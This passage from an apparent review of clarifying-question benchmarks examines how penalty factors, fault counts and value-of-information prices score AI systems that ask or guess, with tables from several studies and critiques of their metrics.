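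Some of the other results need caution. All 11 agents had lower key question coverage in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. GPT5-Coder's coverage, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.53. Li and colleagues conclude that the two tests involve different skills, but the multi-turn test counts every question asked in the conversation, so extra turns alone could only have raised coverage. The agents may have asked less in their first reply when they knew they could continue, or the two tests may count coverage differently. The detailed results by type of ambiguity also list identical numbers for two different single-turn measures, so at least one set must be wrong.

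ClarEval and HiL-Bench also score bundled questions differently. GPT5-Coder averages the fewest turns largely because it puts several questions in one message, which ClarEval rewards because the user replies only once. In HiL-Bench, the same message would get one answer, and the agent would have to ask the remaining questions again separately. An agent tuned for one benchmark would learn a habit that the other penalizes, and neither group of researchers asked users whether they prefer to get questions together or one at a time.

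## Taking points off for needless questions

Ask-F1 and ClarEval's measures score questions about incomplete tasks. A penalty for needless questions can also apply to tasks that are already clear. Kuhn and colleagues published results for six sizes of the penalty they introduced in 2022, so its effects are easy to work out.

### Adjusted accuracy

Their test has 200 clear trivia questions and an ambiguous version of each. The researchers made the questions ambiguous by replacing a name with a pronoun or making a phrase more general. "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?", and "Europe's largest silk producer" became "Europe's largest producer". One piece of information is always enough to restore the original question.

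Adjusted accuracy gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the system asked for clarification on a clear item, the metric multiplies the score by a penalty factor λ between 0 and 1. Kuhn and colleagues set λ to 0.8, a value they call arbitrary, so a correct answer after a needless question earns 0.8 points.

The CLAM paper compares four strategies using text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. With a plain question-answering prompt, the model almost never asked for clarification, so it nearly always guessed. A second prompt told it to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous or imprecise. A third strategy made it ask about every question. The fourth, CLAM, first had the model classify each question using a few labelled examples, then ask only about those it classified as ambiguous.

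| Strategy | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 (no penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (never asks) | 34.25 | 34.25 | 34.25 |
| Told to ask if ambiguous | 37.50 | 37.50 | 37.50 |
| Always asks | 40.37 | 48.25 | 53.50 |
| CLAM (asks selectively) | 53.88 | 54.40 | 54.75 |

Without a penalty, CLAM leads the constant asker by 1.25 points, or five correct answers out of 400. Answer accuracy alone therefore hardly separates a system that always asks from one that chooses when to ask. The lead grows to about 6 points at λ = 0.8 and 13.5 at λ = 0.5. The researchers point out that CLAM comes first at every value of λ, but the size of its lead depends mostly on λ, which they chose arbitrarily.

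These results are now mainly of historical interest, but *CLEAT* still uses CLAM as a baseline. With Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model, CLAM raised the score on a travel task from 26.7 to 46.2 but lowered the scores on two other tasks in the same collection, in one case from 49.1 to 20.3.

The table also shows how severe the penalty must be for always asking to score below never asking. The constant asker scores 27.25 + 26.25λ. The first term comes from the ambiguous half of the test, where it got 109 of 200 questions right, and the second from the clear half, where it got 105 right. The constant guesser scores 34.25 whatever the penalty. The two scores are equal when λ = (34.25 − 27.25)/26.25, or about 0.27. At that point, one needless question takes away almost three quarters of a correct answer's value. The lowest λ in the published results is 0.5.

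That doesn't make 0.27 the right factor. Asking turned many wrong answers into right ones on this test, and plenty of users would accept an occasional needless question for that. But little evidence supports any particular value. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who first answered two questions rated the assistant's answers about as useful as people who didn't (5.6 against 5.4), and felt less need to double-check them. This suggests that relevant questions do little or nothing to make answers seem less useful, but a penalty factor applies to needless ones.

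### The same penalty on a different mix of items

The penalty applies only to clear items, so it has less force when a test has fewer of them. The trivia results allow a rough estimate of how much less. Kuhn and colleagues report that accuracy on the clear questions was about the same for every strategy. If the constant guesser also got 52.5% of them right, its total of 34.25 implies that it got 16% of the ambiguous ones right, compared with 54.5% for the constant asker. With a share π of ambiguous items, the scores are then:

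- constant asker: 54.5π + 52.5(1 − π)λ
- constant guesser: 16π + 52.5(1 − π)

| Share of ambiguous items (π) | Always asks, λ = 0.8 | Never asks | Factor at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.25 | 48.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 45.75 | 41.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 48.25 | 34.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 52.00 | 23.30 | none |

With λ at 0.8, always asking outscores never asking once more than about 21% of the items are ambiguous. Above about 58%, always asking scores higher whatever the penalty factor. Even at λ = 0, where a correct answer after a needless question scores zero, always asking earns more points on the ambiguous items than never asking earns on the whole test. A benchmark maker could choose the factor at which the two policies tie, but that factor would differ for every model because it depends on how many questions the model can answer.

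One recent benchmark does, in effect, set the factor to zero. *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026) presents a system that turns written descriptions of mechanical parts into computer-aided designs. When a description is clear, the system's clarifying agent scores 1 for accepting it and 0 for treating it as ambiguous. When a description is ambiguous, the "efficiency" score is a question-level F1 like Ask-F1.

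The test has 1,000 clear descriptions and 1,469 ambiguous ones. An agent that never asks scores 1,000/2,469, or 0.41. An agent that always asks, and whose questions about the ambiguous descriptions are perfect, still scores higher under the harshest possible factor, at 0.59. As with Ask-F1, though, an agent that asks only vague questions would score 0.

The mix of clear and ambiguous items also makes scores from different tests hard to compare. Claude Sonnet 4.5's efficiency was 0.85 on the main test but 0.60 on a second one, in which people rewrote 100 clear descriptions to make them ambiguous and design experts scored the questions. The score may have dropped because human writers produce harder ambiguities, but the second test also seems to have had no clear items, so the agent couldn't earn easy points by accepting them.

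### What a penalty factor misses

Multiplying a wrong answer's score by 0.8 changes nothing, because the score is already zero. The constant asker in the trivia experiment asked 200 users needless questions but lost points for only the 105 it then answered correctly. The other 95 got a needless question followed by a wrong answer. A better-informed model also loses more points for the same behavior. With λ at 0.8, a model that asks on every clear item loses 18 points per 100 such items if it answers 90% of them correctly, but only 6 if it answers 30% correctly.

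The factor also doesn't depend on how many questions the system asked. This made no difference in the original experiment, where CLAM asked at most one question, but a system that asks five needless questions would lose the same fifth of a point as a system that asks one.

The penalty does not apply to needless questions on ambiguous items. One design description in *Clarify Before You Draw* gives the holes in a metal plate a radius of 8 in one sentence and 10 in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly asked which was right, then also asked the user to confirm the positions of the four holes, which the description listed in full. Adjusted accuracy would take nothing off for the second question, since the item did need clarification. The question-level F1 is 0.67, because one of the two questions was redundant.

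Subtracting an amount for each fault avoids all three problems. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point if the assistant ends up with the user's intended meaning. It then subtracts a small amount for every token (a word or part of a word) the assistant writes, and penalties for faults such as questions that don't help separate the possible meanings or that come after the meaning is settled. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both found the right meaning in just over 79% of conversations. But Scout asked more rounds of questions (an average of 2.1, compared with 1.2), wrote more and had more penalties, so its reward was 0.44, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4.1.

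A penalty can also be too large. K2-Think V2 found the right meaning in 74% of conversations but got a reward of −4.24. A related model, K2-V2, almost never asked and was right in only 39%, yet it got a higher reward, 0.27. K2-Think asked 4.1 rounds of questions per conversation, about twice as many as Scout, but its token penalty was 21 times as high. Most of its lost reward must therefore come from the length of its output, probably including its reasoning, and not from the number of questions. All the requests in this benchmark are ambiguous, so the results again don't show how the penalties work on clear ones.

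*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) penalizes a model for asking questions in more or fewer rounds than the ideal number. Each of its 419 programming tasks is missing one to three facts, and the model may ask one question per round. The score, optimal round adherence, is exp(−(n − K)²/2σ²), where n is the number of rounds with questions, K is the ideal number and σ is about 0.425K. It equals 1 when n = K, 0.5 when the model is off by half of K, and 0.06 when the model never asks.

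Because the formula is symmetrical, it can't show whether a model asks too many questions or too few. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29 questions per task and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.22, while the tasks needed 1.65. Their scores were almost the same, 0.22 and 0.23. The formula also depends only on the number of questions, so three irrelevant questions count as much as three good ones. Judging the questions' content requires a separate measure.

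The definition also seems to contain a mistake. K is the number of missing facts plus one, to allow for the round in which the model writes its code, but n counts only the rounds with questions. If the definition is taken literally, a model that asks the one question a task needs scores 0.5, and a needless second question raises its score to 1. The researchers' program may count the rounds differently.

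### Counting three faults in a conversation

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, counts wrong guesses and bad questions separately. Each test conversation starts with an ambiguous request and a preference set, the smallest list of details that singles out what the user wants. If someone asks about the performance of senior employees, the set might specify how to measure performance, whether "senior" refers to age, rank or joining date, and what the cut-off is.

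The simulated user can reveal only the preferences in the set. If the model asks about one of them, the user states it. If the model asks about anything else, the user replies "Please proceed with your best judgment". If the model's answer violates a preference, the user says which one. The conversation ends when an answer satisfies the whole set, or after ten turns.

The researchers count three faults:

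- Incorrect assumptions: preferences that the user had to correct because the model guessed wrong instead of asking.
- Repeated questions: questions the model had already asked, or that the user had already settled.
- Irrelevant questions: questions about something outside the preference set.

An irrelevant question counts less early in the conversation, when few of the user's preferences are settled. It counts as 1/I^(1 − r/|P|), where I is the number of sensible readings of the request, |P| is the number of preferences, and r is the number settled so far. For a request with four readings and two preferences, an irrelevant question counts as 1/4 at the start, 1/2 once one preference is settled, and 1 when both are.

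This seems fair to a model that is still working out what the user means, but it makes the penalty depend on how many readings the benchmark's makers listed. With 20 readings, an irrelevant opening question would count as only 1/20. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited readings would reduce the penalty to zero, and limit the list to the important and common ones.

Their summary measure is the clean interaction rate, the share of conversations with none of the three faults. The allowance for early questions has no effect on this rate, because an irrelevant question at any point makes a conversation unclean.

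### Why telling a model to ask can help or hurt

The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on three sets of ambiguous requests: AmbigQA, where the model must answer trivia questions, Ambrosia, where it must write a database query, and nvBench 2.0, where it must specify a chart. The "Always clarify" prompt tells the model to clear up every ambiguity and assume nothing. Self-Ask has the model first consider whether it needs to ask a follow-up question, and Intent-Sim has it ask when its estimates of the user's meaning vary enough. The optimized prompt is the researchers' own.

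| Strategy | Answer accuracy | Turns | Incorrect assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (scaled) | Clean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | | | | | | |
| No guidance | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Self-Ask | 65.7% | 1.96 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 30.3% |
| Intent-Sim | 62.0% | 1.85 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 29.6% |
| Always clarify | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
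| Optimized prompt | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |
| Ambrosia | | | | | | |
| No guidance | 66.2% | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36.0% |
| Self-Ask | 67.4% | 1.90 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 37.5% |
| Intent-Sim | 68.5% | 1.83 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 35.8% |
| Always clarify | 61.7% | 3.33 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17.4% |
| Optimized prompt | 68.7% | 2.00 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 44.8% |
| nvBench 2.0 | | | | | | |
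| No guidance | 69.5% | 1.83 | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19.9% |
| Self-Ask | 69.4% | 1.95 | 1.06 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 26.0% |
| Intent-Sim | 68.5% | 1.91 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 20.6% |
| Always clarify | 70.1% | 2.30 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 29.6% |
| Optimized prompt | 69.3% | 2.05 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 32.0% |

Telling GPT-5.4 to ask lowered the clean rate on AmbigQA from 31.8% to 24.6% and on Ambrosia from 36.0% to 17.4%, but raised it on nvBench from 19.9% to 29.6%. A conversation counts as clean only if it has no faults of any kind, so the effect of the instruction depends on whether the model's guesses or its questions go wrong more often, and that varies with the task.

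How often guessing succeeds depends partly on how the benchmark is built. The benchmark tests every request once for each of its readings, so the 1,142 AmbigQA questions become 3,649 conversations, each with a user who wants a different reading. A model that never asks can be right the first time for only one user per question, so its clean rate can't exceed 1,142/3,649, or 31.3%. By the same calculation, the limit is 42.4% on Ambrosia and 33.2% on nvBench.

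Without guidance, GPT-5.4 was at the limit on AmbigQA, fairly close to it on Ambrosia and far below it on nvBench. Its first chart on nvBench often suited none of the users, sometimes because it had guessed which data belonged on which axis. Asking could therefore help more on nvBench than on the other two benchmarks.

The model's questions were also flawed less often there. The table and the chart format leave only a few things to ask about, and the model repeated itself 0.08 times per conversation, compared with 1.83 times on AmbigQA. The researchers describe one pattern in which the user has explained which sense of "why" they meant, but the model keeps dividing that sense into finer ones and asking about each.

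The average number of faults gives a different result again. On nvBench, the three counts add up to 1.16 per conversation without guidance and 1.41 with the instruction to clarify, so the instruction raised the average, even though it also produced more conversations with no faults. The researchers warn that the three counts aren't directly comparable, which is a good reason to report them separately, as they do.

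Treating guesses and questions equally also favors guessing, because the user in this benchmark notices every wrong assumption and corrects it at once, so a bad guess usually adds just one turn. This is realistic for a user who can see that they got the wrong chart, but not for one who can't check the answer. The corrections also supply the same facts that good questions would have, which explains why answer accuracy differs so little between strategies.

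The benchmark also penalizes guessing by giving every reading the same weight, although most people who type an ambiguous question may want the most common one. Dutta and colleagues chose equal weights so that the results wouldn't favor particular preferences. But if 80% of users wanted the common reading, a model that always assumed it could have a clean rate of 80% without asking anything.

### The optimized prompt

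To write a better prompt, the researchers collected 600 conversations, 100 for each combination of the three sets and two strategies (no guidance and always clarify). An AI coding tool read them along with their fault counts, looked for recurring mistakes and revised the prompt to prevent them. They then repeated the process with the conversations in reverse order and kept only the instructions that appeared in both versions. The final prompt has eight rules, including asking only about genuine ambiguities, putting all questions in one message, accepting each answer as final and not assuming the best-known reading.

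This prompt had the highest clean rate on all three sets. It beat no guidance by 7.7 points on AmbigQA, 8.7 on Ambrosia and 12.1 on nvBench, and it beat the best alternative on each set by 7.7, 7.3 and 2.4 points. Its clean rate had an average standard deviation of 2.8 points over five repeated runs, so its lead over "always clarify" on nvBench could be chance, but the other two leads are probably real.

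The researchers also call the prompt Pareto-optimal, meaning no other strategy does at least as well on all three fault counts and better on one. That is true but proves little, because it is also true of "always clarify", which has the fewest incorrect assumptions on every set. With the optimized prompt, the model makes fewer incorrect assumptions than with no guidance, but it asks more irrelevant questions on all three sets.

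The comparison with no guidance isn't quite even. The optimized prompt and the "always clarify" prompt both begin by stating that the queries are ambiguous, which is the correct label for every item in the test. The model without guidance isn't given this information, so some of the optimized prompt's gain may come from that one sentence.

The sentence is true here because every request is ambiguous. On a clear request, it would be false and might well lead to needless questions, which this test can't detect. Clear requests would be easy to add. Each would have an empty preference set, so any question would count as irrelevant and a direct answer would count as clean.

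A few needless questions would cancel the optimized prompt's gain on AmbigQA, which is 7.65 points on ambiguous requests. Suppose 30% of requests are ambiguous, as in the invented test, and the model without guidance never asks about the clear ones. The gain is then worth 0.3 × 7.65, or about 2.3 points overall. If the optimized prompt made the model ask about 3.3% of the clear requests, it would lose 0.7 × 3.3, also about 2.3 points, and the two prompts would tie.

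## Expected utility and the price of a question

A penalty factor reduces a correct answer's value by a fraction, and the clean interaction rate treats a wrong guess and a bad question as equal faults. Expected utility puts outcomes and questions on one scale. A system earns utility for the outcome and loses a fixed amount, the question price c, for every question it asks. The best policy has the highest average total, and it may be to always ask, never ask or do something in between.

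### When a question is worth asking

Suppose that 80% of the people who type "When did he land on the moon?" want the date of Apollo 11 and the other 20% want the date of Apollo 12, Alan Bean's mission. A correct date is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. A system that guesses should say 20 July 1969, which earns 0.8 on average. A system that first asks which mission the user means can give everyone the right date and earn 1. The user's answer raises the expected score by 0.2, so the question is worth asking if its price is below 0.2. This improvement is called the value of information, a concept from 1960s decision theory.

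In general, let b(θ) be the probability that the user wants θ, and U(θ, a) the utility of action a for a user who wants θ. The calculation has three steps:

- Acting now is worth V(b), the highest value of Σ b(θ)U(θ, a) that any action a can reach.
- Acting after question q is worth Σ p(y)V(b_y) on average, where p(y) is the probability of the answer y and b_y stands for the system's beliefs after hearing it.
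- The value of information, VoI(q), is the second amount minus the first.

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent picks the question q with the highest VoI(q) − c and asks it if that value is above zero.

A system with correct probabilities never expects to do worse after hearing a reply, because it can ignore the reply. VoI(q) is therefore never negative, and without a price on questions the rule would never penalize asking. But a question can remove uncertainty and still have a VoI of zero. Suppose the system already knows that the user means one of the two men who landed with Apollo 11. Asking "Armstrong or Aldrin?" would settle who "he" is, but both men landed on the same day, so the reply can't change the system's answer.

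Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, applied this reasoning to spoken dialogue. They observed that people seem to weigh the trouble of asking for clarification now against that of sorting out a misunderstanding later. Their Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype for the front desks at Microsoft, estimated the probability that it had misheard or misunderstood a visitor and chose the action with the highest expected utility. When a visitor clearly asked for Fred Smith, it offered to call him. When another visitor rambled about a friend on the third floor, the speech recognizer garbled the words and the most likely goal had a probability of only about one half, so the system asked the visitor to repeat the request.

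*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) uses a related quantity, the expected value of perfect information, to rank questions that people might ask about technical posts on the question-and-answer network StackExchange. It multiplies the probability of each possible answer by the usefulness of the post with that answer added, then sums the results. For a post about a problem with Ubuntu, "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking about the make of the wifi card is unlikely to help, and asking whether the user has one exact version of the system will probably get an unhelpful "no". The formula leaves out the value of acting now. That value is the same for every question, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. It does matter for deciding whether to ask at all, but the model always ranks questions and has no option to ask nothing.

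Evaluating questions one at a time can also go wrong. Paek and Horvitz note that an exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of observations, so systems usually evaluate only the next one. On a HiL-Bench task with four blockers, the first answer alone leaves the chance of success at about zero. A system that looks one question ahead would therefore find the first question worthless and never start asking, even if all four answers together would let it succeed.

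### Break-even prices on the invented test

Suppose that on the invented test, a guess on an ambiguous request is wrong with probability w, a wrong answer carries a penalty of L, and one question, with a penalty of c, always settles what the user meant. Always asking then loses c per request. Never asking loses an average of wL on each of the 30% of requests that are ambiguous, or 0.3wL per request over the whole test. Always asking therefore scores better only when c is below 0.3wL. If a share π of requests is ambiguous, the break-even value of c is πwL.

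The table gives the total loss over the 100 requests for w = 0.5 and L = 1. At these values, the break-even price is 0.15.

| Agent | Loss | c = 0.02 | c = 0.10 | c = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant asker | 100c | 2.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Constant guesser | 15 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Coin-flipper | 50c + 7.5 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| Selective agent | 31c + 3 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 18.5 |

The constant asker has the lowest loss when the price of a question is below about 0.04, the selective agent between about 0.04 and 0.39, and the constant guesser above that. At the lowest prices, the selective agent's six missed questions add more loss than the constant asker's 70 needless ones. The coin-flipper never comes first because its loss is always halfway between those of the two constant policies.

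The price also affects which questions count as needed. An agent that asks about exactly the 30 ambiguous requests loses 30c, which is more than the constant guesser loses once c exceeds wL, which is 0.5 here. Above that price, an agent should not ask about these requests, even though they are ambiguous.

### A reference game with a price of 0.1

Khebour and Krishnaswamy included this trade-off in their shopping game, built from SIMMC 2.1, a public collection of shopping dialogues. Each episode ends when the system names an object. A correct choice earns +1, a wrong one earns −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. The system may ask up to three questions, each about one of eleven attributes, such as the object's brand, its price or which side of the scene it is on. The mean reward is therefore (2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × the average number of questions.

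The researchers also calculated how many questions each episode needs. They used an oracle that knows the right object and keeps asking about the attribute that best divides the remaining candidates until only one is left. Of the 2,483 test episodes, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one and 184 need two. The other 48 either need three or more or can't be resolved with the available attributes.

All the policies in the table use the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The last four rows are trained versions.

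| Policy | Accuracy | Questions per episode | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 79.2% | 0 | 0.584 |
| Left to decide for itself | 78.2% | 0.79 | 0.486 |
| Asks when its confidence is low | 84.5% | 0.44 | 0.646 |
| Always asks exactly once | 89.2% | 1.00 | 0.684 |
| Imitation of the oracle | 99.0% | 0.43 | 0.938 |
| GRPO | 98.3% | 0.39 | 0.926 |
| ArCHer | 97.9% | 0.40 | 0.918 |
| BACE | 99.2% | 0.43 | 0.940 |

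At a price of 0.1 per question, always asking once earns more reward than asking only when confidence is low, even though over two thirds of its questions are unnecessary. It raises accuracy by ten percentage points over never asking, which adds 0.20 in reward before the price is subtracted, because each corrected error adds 2. Never asking would therefore earn more at any price above 0.20.

A constant asker would do even better with better questions. Khebour and Krishnaswamy did not test one, but their counts allow a rough estimate. Suppose a policy asks one well-chosen question on every episode, correctly answers all 2,251 episodes that need at most one question, and guesses at even odds on the 232 harder ones. Its accuracy would be 95.3% and its reward about 0.81, and never asking would score higher only if the price of a question rose above about 0.32. If a single question removed every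 error, the break-even price would be 0.42, which is πwL for this test, where π is 0.31, w is 0.66 and L is 2. The gap between 0.42 and the measured 0.20 comes from episodes that need more than one question and from poorly chosen questions.

The trained policies are far better than any of these. The imitation model learned from examples of the oracle's decisions, and the other three methods start from that model and use reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model play each episode four times and reinforces the runs that scored above the average of the four, giving every turn in a run the same credit. ArCHer trains a critic, a second network that estimates the value of each possible reply, and uses it both to choose between asking and answering and to improve the model's wording.

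BACE, the researchers' method, leaves the imitation model unchanged. At each turn, that model writes one possible question and one possible answer, and a small trained chooser estimates the value of each and picks the better one. The chooser also uses the customer's replies to track which candidates are still possible.

GRPO and ArCHer ended up slightly worse than the model they started from, mostly because they answered too early when an episode needed several questions. On episodes that need two questions, BACE asked exactly two and then chose correctly in 85% of cases. Imitation did so in 86%, GRPO in 66% and ArCHer in 62%. One of the five GRPO training runs mostly stopped asking second questions. The averages for a smaller development set imply that one run never asked a question there, which is hard to reconcile with the test set, where every run asked questions.

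BACE's lead over imitation is only 0.002, or about five more correct choices in 2,483 episodes, and each run takes at least 18 extra hours of computation. BACE helped more in a follow-up experiment that started from a weaker imitation model, where it raised the reward from 0.908 to 0.945.

None of this shows that a model can weigh the price of a question against its benefit. With two candidates left, a guess earns 0 on average and a certain answer earns 1, so a question that identifies the right candidate is worth ten times its price of 0.1. The best policy is therefore to keep asking until one candidate is left, and over 99% of BACE's decisions follow that rule. The researchers point out that the imitation model would make the same decisions at any price. They trained and tested the other methods only at 0.1, so nobody knows whether BACE would learn to guess if the price were much higher.

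Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge that their results come from one text-only dataset, that the system gets a complete list of candidates, and that the scripted customer always answers exactly. In 402 of the 782 ambiguous episodes, the later dialogue didn't identify a single object, so the researchers set the customer's target to the first of two possible objects or to one picked at random. This doesn't change which questions are useful, but it may make guessing less successful than it would be with real customers, who probably prefer some objects to others. The break-even prices would then be too high.

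### Agents that estimate the value of a question

Outside such a game, a system has to estimate the probabilities itself. The agent built by Dong and colleagues uses a language model to estimate how likely each possible intent is and to predict the user's replies to a few closed questions, then re-estimates those probabilities for each predicted reply. One test is a guessing game in which the agent earns 1 for naming the right animal and 10 for naming the right disease. The table compares the agent, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a policy that always asks five questions.

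| Question price | Value-of-information agent | Always asks five questions | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | −4.60 | 0 |

The five-question scores follow the line 6.4 − 55c, so never asking scores higher once the price exceeds about 0.12. The value-of-information agent scored highest of all the methods tested at prices up to 0.05. At 0.10 it lost to an agent that asks until its confidence reaches 50%, which scored 2.28, and at 0.20 it did worse than never asking. The value-of-information agent asks only when it expects to gain more than the price, so with accurate estimates it shouldn't do worse than never asking on average. It must have overestimated what its questions would achieve, and the models' probabilities were indeed less reliable for diseases than for animals.

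Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free because it needs no tuned confidence threshold, but someone still has to supply the price of a question and the value of each outcome.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, which does the same for open-ended requests. For a trivia question, a language model writes five guesses about what the user means and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. The agent drafts an answer and scores it against each guess, and the weighted average is the value of answering now. It then writes five possible clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each of the five intents, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores it. The agent asks the best question if doing so leads to a higher average score than answering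 now, after subtracting the prices.

The penalty here depends on the number of words. A message carries no penalty up to a set length, after which the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice that length. Short questions therefore carry no penalty of their own, but the word budget still affects how often the agent asks. With Llama 3.1 8B on 380 test cases from CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous trivia questions, the agent asked 1.9 questions per conversation under the tightest budget and 5.6 under the loosest. A language-model judge rated the correctness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.537 under the tightest budget and 0.553 under the loosest. Answering directly scored 0.495, and a model that had seen the reference answer scored 0.619.

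To compare methods, the researchers subtract a price for each question from the correctness score. They report that REVOIR beats the baselines at any price above 0.008, except in a range of lower prices where taking the best of 20 sampled replies does better. But with the tightest budget they tested, their figures show REVOIR gaining 0.042 in correctness over direct answers for 1.94 questions, or about 0.022 per question. Above that price, never asking would score higher. REVOIR therefore beats both direct answering and best-of-20 sampling only over a narrow range of prices.

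In the second test, ADAPT, an agent prepares meals in a simulated kitchen for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The penalty for each question is only 0.0005. REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asks. That lead seems to come from the examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, because without them REVOIR only matched that agent. But it asked one eleventh as many questions, which is better evidence that it asks selectively than the six-point lead is.

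Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also had the simulated trivia user dismiss a fifth of the agent's questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still had the highest correctness when the agent's first answer was final. The researchers acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one question ahead, can't freely mix questions with actions, and hasn't been tested with real users.

### Where the price should come from

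The user's time is the most direct basis for setting the penalty for a question. If answering a question takes 20 seconds and correcting a wrong result takes ten minutes, a question is worth asking when it lowers the chance of a wrong result by more than 20/600, or about three percentage points. Paek and Horvitz proposed estimating such values through experiments with users or by asking them directly. The three 2026 studies did neither. Khebour and Krishnaswamy simply set a penalty, Dong and colleagues tried several, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assumed that users would state how much they are willing to read and write.

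A constant penalty per question is also a simplification, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. A fifth question probably annoys people more than the first, and a question that interrupts other work is worse than one that arrives while the user is still at the keyboard.

Long answers take up the user's time, as questions do. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat every clarifying method in the trivia test by answering immediately and covering several readings. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions, while GPT-5.4-mini named only the one from the 1947 film. The judge didn't penalize length. A benchmark that penalizes questions but not long answers will favor systems that answer as many readings as they can.

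Whether a question is worth asking depends on the harm from a wrong answer as well as the question's price. At a price of 0.05, a question must raise the chance of a correct guess by five percentage points if correctly guessing an animal is worth 1, but by only half a point if correctly guessing a disease is worth 10. A fixed confidence threshold treats both cases alike. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the value-of-information agent kept asking about a diagnosis for several rounds after a threshold would have stopped it.

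Harm is smaller when the user can reverse a mistake. Suppose users always notice a wrong answer, and correcting it is no more trouble than answering a question. Guessing first then puts the user to trouble c with probability w, while asking first does so every time, so guessing is always less trouble on average. In the trivia test, REVOIR asked less when the simulated user could correct answers. The Llama agent with the tightest budget asked 1.0 questions per conversation instead of 1.9. The total of questions and corrections fell at larger budgets but rose from 1.9 to 2.2 at the tightest one, though Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write only that it fell.

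These results depend on the user catching the mistakes. When people judged the same answers as the simulated user, they accepted 10 of the 18 it had rejected. Six of those ten looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Where users are unlikely to notice a mistake, a benchmark should set L to the full harm of the mistake, even if it would be easy to fix.

### How the value of an answer changes during a task

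In a long task, the value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this using 84 of the tasks from which Pu and colleagues had removed information. Agents couldn't ask questions, but a message supplied the missing fact at a set point, for example "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message came after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model needed with full instructions. The experiment included four models and over 6,000 runs.

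The table shows the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts. The tool tasks take 6 to 20 actions, and the coding tasks come from real software projects. "Goal" means that the instructions left the desired result unclear, and "input" means that they didn't specify which data to use.

| Missing fact | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
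| Tool tasks, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Tool tasks, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Coding tasks, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Coding tasks, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

If a finished task is worth 1, subtracting the last column gives the highest price at which the fact is still worth asking for. When the fact is the goal of a tool task, that price falls from 0.38 at the 10% point to 0.10 at 30% and zero by 70%. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants a CSV file but the agents assume JSON. By the halfway point, two of the three models must discard several steps to switch, and by 90% all three have finished in the wrong format.

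The tool tasks are so short that the 10% point comes after the first or second action. The steep fall therefore mostly reflects the difference between learning the goal at the very start and learning it a few steps later. The fall is also based on 18 combinations of model and task, of which 14 succeeded at the 10% point and 9 at the 30% point.

The paper's abstract goes further and says that any clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no clarification at all. The results only partly support this. On the tool tasks, late information about inputs coincided with a lower success rate, 0.25 against 0.33. But on the coding tasks, supplying a missing goal or input at the 90% point still raised success by 12 to 25 points. In a third set of tasks, which simulate office work, even agents with full instructions succeeded too rarely for timing to make a clear difference.

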